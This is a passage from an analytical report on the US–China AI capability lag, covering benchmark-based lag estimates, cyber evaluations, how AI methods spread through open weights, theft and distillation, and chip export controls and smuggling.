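Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch counts months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Since every score is an estimate, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This rule favors the open model. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag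 came to six months.

The remaining month probably comes from the frontier moving in jumps. It went from 150.3 points to 153.1 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A model that scores 151 counts as behind only from that day, but a smooth line between the two scores would have passed 151 a month earlier.

Some lags also depend on the day they are measured. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. Raschka, counting to 3 December, put the lag at 93 days. A lag measured this way grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. An average over every day, such as Epoch's, will therefore be longer than the lag on release dates alone.

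### DeepSeek R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The table applies the same calculation to individual releases. Each lag is the time since the release of the first American model with at least the same score from Epoch.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
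| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

R1, the first Chinese release to alarm American investors, is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that R1 came four months after OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, and that Nvidia's share price fell almost 20% a few days after R1's release. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI released its preview of o1. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than the preview and lower only than the finished o1, which was released 34 days before R1.

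*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two gaps. The *backward-looking* gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the *forward-looking* gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The shorter figure for R1, one month, is a backward-looking gap, so it does not mean that China was a month from the frontier. No Chinese model in Epoch's list reached o1's score until July 2025, seven months after o1.

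R1 was also much weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed R1 as scoring 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 63%. Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but trailed Claude Opus 4, an American model from May 2025, at repairing software.

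Estimates of the lag can vary widely even for a single model, such as GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it level with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI estimated a lag of four months on cyber tasks and six months overall. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6, which was already four months old, scored 60%.

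UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two kinds of cyber task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6. The lag was longer on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps, where GLM-5.2 was similar only to Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it looked very close to the frontier on general tests. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* called it only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (carrying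 out tasks with software tools), and none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics.

scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half from the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary ECI score. Epoch has since given K3 a higher score, 157.3, but the uncertainty remains large. The 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to lags from seven months down to three.

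K3 was far behind the best models on cyber tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly within a week of its announcement. In one benchmark, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

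The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of theirs.

These results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating rests on the browser benchmark alone, and the simulated network had no defenders. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safety filters, so the comparison is with what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

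K3 did better when the browser benchmark gave credit for partial progress, scoring 32%. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, scored 57%. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two reports. Much of K3's disadvantage still seems to have been in finishing attacks, which an average score partly hides.

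### Has the lag shrunk?

China's lag shrank a great deal between the spring of 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 was still below GPT-4, and the release of R1. Whether it has shrunk since then depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that DeepSeek's lag fell from 9.8 months for V3 (December 2024) to 2.2 months for V4 Pro (April 2026). On Epoch's scores, it rose from 3.4 months to 8.5 between the same two models.

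Coding probably explains much of this. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured the lag of open models separately on 18 datasets. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on its coding index but rose moderately on most of the others, and the average stayed just under five months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicts that they will stay close in coding because there is so much public code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. Distillation may have helped too.

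Forecasts of when open models will overtake closed ones have the same problem. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about eleven months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. If trends on the Artificial Analysis index continue, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will lead by late 2027, but if trends on ECI continue, they will never catch up. On the date forecast in Doubleword's title, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

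The evidence for late 2026 conflicts. In September, Tom's Hardware reported from Mozilla's data that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, partly by adding some on which Chinese models do worse, such as a test of how often a model makes things up. Raschka used the same company's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time, and found a three-month lag in early December. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware mentions is a forecast of what restrictions on chips and distillation might do, and nobody has measured a lag that long.

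Comparisons that use one method throughout show little change. Epoch AI found that open models were three months and 7 points behind for the period up to October 2025, and the figures for early 2026 are four months and 8 points. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch's October figure of 6–7 months is no shorter. The Chinese models that set new national records on ECI were about 7 months behind at the end of 2025 and 4–5.5 months behind from April to July 2026. The improvement may be real, but it is no larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

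The lag on broad tests has therefore probably stayed between four and eight months since late 2025. Researchers have repeatedly reported a lag of months, yet, as Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, people still describe China as "catching up". The steady lag is some evidence about the technology-gap model. In the logistic version of that model, a follower can fall behind for good when the frontier speeds up. The frontier gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has gained 14 a year since, yet China's lag is shorter than it was in early 2024. Each month of lag is now worth more than twice as many points, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller capability gap.

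All of these estimates use public release dates, but companies have better models internally than the ones they have released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add another month to the true lag. That is a guess, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold their models back.

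### France, South Korea and the rest

Other countries are much further behind than China, and at least one has been losing ground. France's Mistral AI is the only European company that regularly appears in these comparisons. Counting back to the first American model with the same ECI score, as above, gives:

| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
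| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 7.8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 months |

In mid-2024, Mistral was closer to the frontier than any Chinese company. Its scores then rose by about 8.5 points a year while the frontier rose by 14, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days before Mistral's Medium 3.5, scored almost 7 points higher. This is what the logistic version predicts for a follower that cannot absorb new techniques fast enough. But Mistral is only one company, and its "Medium" models may not show the best it could do with more computing power. scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent but lags because it has not shown any meaningful interest in competing.

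Mistral still led the developers from other countries. It made the only non-Chinese open model in the top 25 of an Arena ranking that Stanford researchers analysed in 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The United Arab Emirates published several large Falcon models in 2023, but the newest Falcon model in Epoch AI's list dates from May 2024 and scored below the first GPT-4.

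As of early August 2026, Epoch's list includes no models from South Korea, Japan or India. Their lag is unknown, because Epoch scores a model only if enough benchmark results for it are public. But a lag as short as China's is unlikely, because a model near the frontier would attract testers.

A country can use a model even if none of its companies could have built it. A company in Seoul or Paris could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and have a model two months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. Running such a model is harder than downloading it. The earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Even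 so, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

This kind of access lasts only as long as foreign companies keep publishing their best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, sells the larger version of Qwen 4 only as an online service.

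## How abilities are copied across borders

A Chinese model may match an American one six months later because its developers made the same discoveries themselves or copied them. The difference matters because a leader can try to prevent copying but can do little about a rival's own research.

| Route | What the follower gets | How soon | What it saves | What the leader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
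| Published methods | An idea, and evidence that it works | The day the paper appears | Experiments that would have failed | Stop publishing |
| Open weights | The whole model | Hours | All the training | Keep the next model's weights secret |
| Staff who change employer | Unpublished methods and practical skill | Days to months | Failed experiments and costly mistakes | Pay more, divide up secrets, restrict travel |
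| Theft | Anything from one sentence to the whole model | Hours, once the thief has access | Up to all the training | Improve security |
| Distillation | Examples of what the model can do | Weeks to months | Some training data and research | Block accounts, hide the model's reasoning |

### Published methods

A follower can learn from a paper which of many possible experiments is worth running, but still needs chips and engineers who can make the method work in a large model. Leaders can stop publishing, as the biggest American companies largely have, but even a product announcement can reveal useful information, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

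Methods also spread from China to the United States. DeepSeek's best-known example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Deciding how much credit each attempt deserves is difficult, because solving a hard problem should count for more than solving an easy one. An earlier method, published by OpenAI researchers in 2017, uses a second model to predict how well the first will do. The second model is often as large as the first, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power.

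GRPO does without the second model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average score of the group replaces the prediction:

credit for an attempt = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a credit of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct attempt gets only 0.4. If all eight are correct, the model learns nothing from the problem. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, and DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1.

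In 2025 Nvidia used GRPO to train its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, and Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral. Nvidia was thus using a Chinese adaptation of an American idea, one that needs less computing power than the original. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they train their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use GRPO or other Chinese methods.

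GRPO disproves the claim that Chinese companies only copy, though a single method can't show how much of their progress is original. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called Chinese AI scientists genuinely innovative in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She also warned the committee against basing policy on the assumption that their advances rest solely on theft. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan could not have copied much of the engineering for that from companies that train on Nvidia chips.

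### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the entire cost of training it. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 takes less than four hours to download at a gigabit per second. The developer then has no control over the copy, which runs on someone else's machines without contacting the developer, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. Deleting the original file would leave every copy in place, and a new owner can train the model to stop refusing requests. UK AISI therefore describes the growing cyber skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

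American companies quickly used what China published. Within a month of R1's release, the search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how the company trained an open model from Meta on R1's answers, which brought it close to R1's level. Nvidia then applied GRPO, and the finished model scored 76% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek had itself published versions of Meta's open models trained on R1's answers.

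Many American start-ups build on Kimi and other Chinese open models, as the Carnegie researchers noted, but nobody has a good count. Gul reports that within a year of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi releasing its first model, its models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because they come from many countries and have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models.

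The Trump administration has barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But banning government use of a foreign model does not prevent anyone from studying the model or copying what is useful in it.

### Employees and thieves

Toner uses the term *algorithmic secrets* for the unpublished methods behind a model, including its design, the order of its training steps and practical know-how. Such a secret may be only a sentence long, and researchers often carry it in their heads to a new employer. They can share a secret that short on their first day, but teaching colleagues how to keep a large training run going takes longer.

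Employers have few ways to stop researchers from taking what they know to a competitor. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can sue over stolen documents, but it can hardly prove that a former employee shared a memory of which experiment failed. China requires travel permits for AI staff, which is a much less targeted restriction. Career data show where researchers went but not what they told their new colleagues, so the amount of knowledge that spreads this way is unknown.

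Theft leaves a better record, at least when someone notices. Toner describes three cases:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its models.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
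- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

The thieves took methods, chip information and data, but not the weights of a frontier model. Stolen weights would be worth far more, because a thief could run the model at once and develop it further, so the lag would briefly be zero. But weights are easier to guard than methods, because a file of several terabytes is harder to copy out unnoticed than a sentence in a chat message. Chip designs are less useful to steal, because a thief also needs an advanced factory, and Taiwan's TSMC operates most of those.

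According to Toner, the research organisation RAND found in 2024 that AI companies could immediately improve their security in many areas but would need large investments to resist more sophisticated attackers. There may also be cases that nobody has detected, just as Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project went unnoticed for years.

### What distillation can transfer

Toner describes distillation as a way for a company to speed up or skip some stages of development. Toner says nobody can steal a whole model this way, because it does not give the company its rival's weights, design or training methods. The company still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

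*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, with reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems. DeepSeek's researchers tried each method on a medium-sized Qwen model from Alibaba. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The distilled version, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to generate, scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. For a model of that size, distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning and needed much less computing power. DeepSeek added that getting beyond the present frontier might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

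This probably overstates what a Chinese company can get from Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek had all of R1's written reasoning, whereas American companies usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, or none of it. A model learns more from seeing how each problem was solved than from seeing only the answers. The Qwen model was also much weaker than R1, so it had more to learn than a Chinese frontier model has today.

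### Allegations and denials

Anthropic made the first detailed public accusation of distillation in February 2026. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation in a memo to a House committee, which Mahmood cites in written testimony.

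By September, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had grown to nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the company attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had traced much of a campaign that began in July to people linked to Moonshot, and that it had found related activity among more than 15,000 users.

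A count of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the replies to customers as Kimi's, which it could have done without training on them. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil its own R1, while the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax are 16 times the number of those examples. On these figures, copying Claude is a more plausible explanation for MiniMax's progress than for DeepSeek's. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which could help even in small amounts.

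The strongest claim so far came on 8 September 2026, when three American security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. According to the agencies, as reported in The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, distillation reduces a follower's need for computing power, electricity and basic research.

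The details do not fully support that claim. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the twelve, including GPT-5, came out after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but their list still cannot explain the performance of the original R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so the data probably affected only the last stage of training. The agencies include GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

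The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's own report had said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. On either account, the figure understates what another company would have to spend to build the same model from scratch.

China's government calls the accusations unfounded, says that many AI companies use distillation, and accuses the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design, which could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples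 generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the model R1 was built on had probably learned from AI-written text on the web. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told the journal that he couldn't be certain, but other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested its method worked well enough without such copying.

No independent study has measured how much distillation improves Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this the core question. Toner concluded in April that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that several other factors matter at least as much. The agencies may have secret evidence she lacked, but they have not published an estimate of how good Chinese models would be without distillation.

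The test results are only indirect evidence. K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. That fits the results, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. Anthropic also accuses Z.ai of distilling the hacking abilities of American models, so its filters evidently did not stop everyone.

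Almost all of this evidence comes from parties with an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. In its February statement, it argued that Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models. The American government also defends the controls, while Chinese companies want investors and customers to believe their work is original. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that could settle the question.

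### Tighter defences

American companies have recently tried to make copying harder, and early results suggest that copying does not guarantee a short lag. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers obtained by about 90 to 99%. The company had made it much harder to extract Claude's hidden reasoning and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek is reportedly also having trouble with hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

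Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so when a distiller finds a new way to avoid detection, that also looks like a success for Anthropic. The remaining copying could still be useful to distillers. One per cent of 200 million exchanges is 2 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment with R1. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the fall in reasoning text, not in the number of exchanges.

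Later in October, unnamed sources told the technology news site The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. When OpenAI tightened its defences as well, Chinese developers rushed to distil Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has also turned to Meta's models.

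A follower therefore needs only one poorly defended model near the frontier. If that model is a month behind the best one, good defences everywhere else delay the follower by roughly a month. For this reason, the American security agencies urged companies to share what they know about suspicious accounts. They also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Toner warns that many such measures would also affect legitimate customers. In June, Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 to develop competing models and decided not to tell the affected users. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believes this was the first time the company had announced restrictions that users could not see.

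In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. By November, the companies' own defences seemed to be having some effect. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped to delay GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had meant to release that month. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead.

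How much the lag will grow depends on how much of all copying is distillation. In the earlier example of the technology-gap model, the lag settles at 3 months. Removing a quarter of all copying would lengthen it to 4 months, and removing half to 6. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a two-month-old American model when Moonshot published its weights in November, but it is a poor test of the new defences. International Business Times UK reported that Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra for training data once Claude became harder to copy, and that OpenAI's defences were looser at the time.

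Models released in 2027 will be a better test, though new limits on computing power may also delay them. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power in other countries. Moonshot, which prefers to rent its chips abroad, expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access completely. If its next model, Kimi K4, is late, it will be hard to separate the effect of the defences against distillation from that of the chip shortage.

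## Who has the chips, and what export controls have done

An engineer who moves abroad takes her knowledge of training methods with her, and anyone can download an open-weight model within hours. Chips spread more slowly because no country makes the best ones alone. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced of these machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of it.

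A government that controls one of these steps can hold up a country that has mastered the others, as the United States hoped to do with uranium in the 1940s. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's best machines to China since 2019, according to a podcast episode on Chinese AI from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit best known for career advice. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and expose each layer of silicon several times, which is slower and costs more. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold advantage to last until at least 2030.

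Lithography is spreading too, but slowly. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch thinks China's own machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

### Counting by location, owner or user

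Published estimates of each country's share of chips differ largely because they count different things. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems, perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that control them, wherever the chips are.

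| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known large systems, by location | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, customs data | AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI, ownership data | AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | 13 or more |

The American figure in the last row covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. China's share in the first row may be too low, because outsiders know little about its data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on large systems as lower bounds. Just Security quotes an earlier Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% and China 14%. That analysis probably used the same data, so it doesn't independently confirm the first row.

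80,000 Hours says the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power", but does not give a source or say what the figure counts. Neither count by location gives a ratio close to 16, but the count by ownership does if it includes smaller American owners as well as the five giants. If the figure is based on ownership, it leaves out smuggled chips and treats chips that Chinese companies rent from American companies as American.

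Leaving out smuggled and rented chips understates China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Including them raises China's total by half and lowers a ratio of 16 to about 10. Rented chips would lower it further, but none of these counts includes them.

A count of chips by who uses them would be the best guide to who can train which models, and the closest substitute is company spending on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But those are two of China's smaller developers, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford far more.

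Most other countries have few AI chips or none. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu surveyed the chips in public clouds, which rent computing power to any paying customer. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises such a census, which sorts countries into three groups. A few countries, the "Compute North", have enough chips to develop AI models. Countries in the "Compute South" have chips suited mainly to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity. A company in a Compute Desert country can still rent chips abroad, but its access then depends on a foreign company and the laws of at least one foreign government.

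### The rules since 2022

American rules restrict chips based on their performance, so Nvidia has twice designed a weaker chip for China that stayed within the limits. Both times, the government then restricted that chip too.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by sorting countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

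| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on all advanced AI chips for China | Nvidia sold China a slower chip, the H800; little smuggling by late 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered the H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, and China bought almost $18 billion worth; reporters found widespread smuggling in 2024 (Epoch AI) |
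| December 2024 | Ban on selling HBM to China | Huawei used up stockpiles and smuggled memory (Epoch AI) |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn in May | No effect to measure |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20; eased in July | Over $1 billion of chips smuggled in about three months; China then restricted H20 imports itself (Epoch AI) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the more powerful H200 approved | Beijing told its AI companies to hold off (80,000 Hours) |
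| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale rental to Chinese companies abroad | Unused capacity in Asian data centres (Tom's Hardware); forecasts of delayed models |

The early controls slowed the legal chip trade with China but did not stop it. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% to about 17%, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. Nvidia's sales there may not have fallen, though, because its total revenue was growing so fast. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million AI chips to China, five times as many as Huawei made, by Epoch AI's count.

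Beijing did more than Washington to keep American chips out of China in the two most recent decisions on sales there. In August 2025, after the United States had again allowed sales of the H20, Beijing warned companies against buying it, citing security and quality concerns. Sales of the H200 then stalled in the same way, so it is hard to blame American controls for all of China's chip shortage since then.

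The November 2026 rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. American suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or any of about twenty other countries. The Vanguard USA gives the limit as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures describe the same limit, because the newer chips are more than twice as powerful. Either number is far too small for a frontier model. Early in 2025, a guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* put the number of chips behind current systems at around 20,000.

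Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by renting through a subsidiary or by having someone else train its model. Importing the chips into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly. The easiest way for these five countries to get advanced chips is therefore to host an American company's data centre.

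### Smuggling

Epoch measures smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Indictments and news reports describe cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for allegations that may be false, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, Epoch estimates the total at about 530,000.

Epoch made a second estimate from sales inside China. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so reporters can find the sellers and ask how much they sell. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by their likely sales and got about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates into one of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch guessed that about a quarter is detected, partly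 by analogy with tax evasion.

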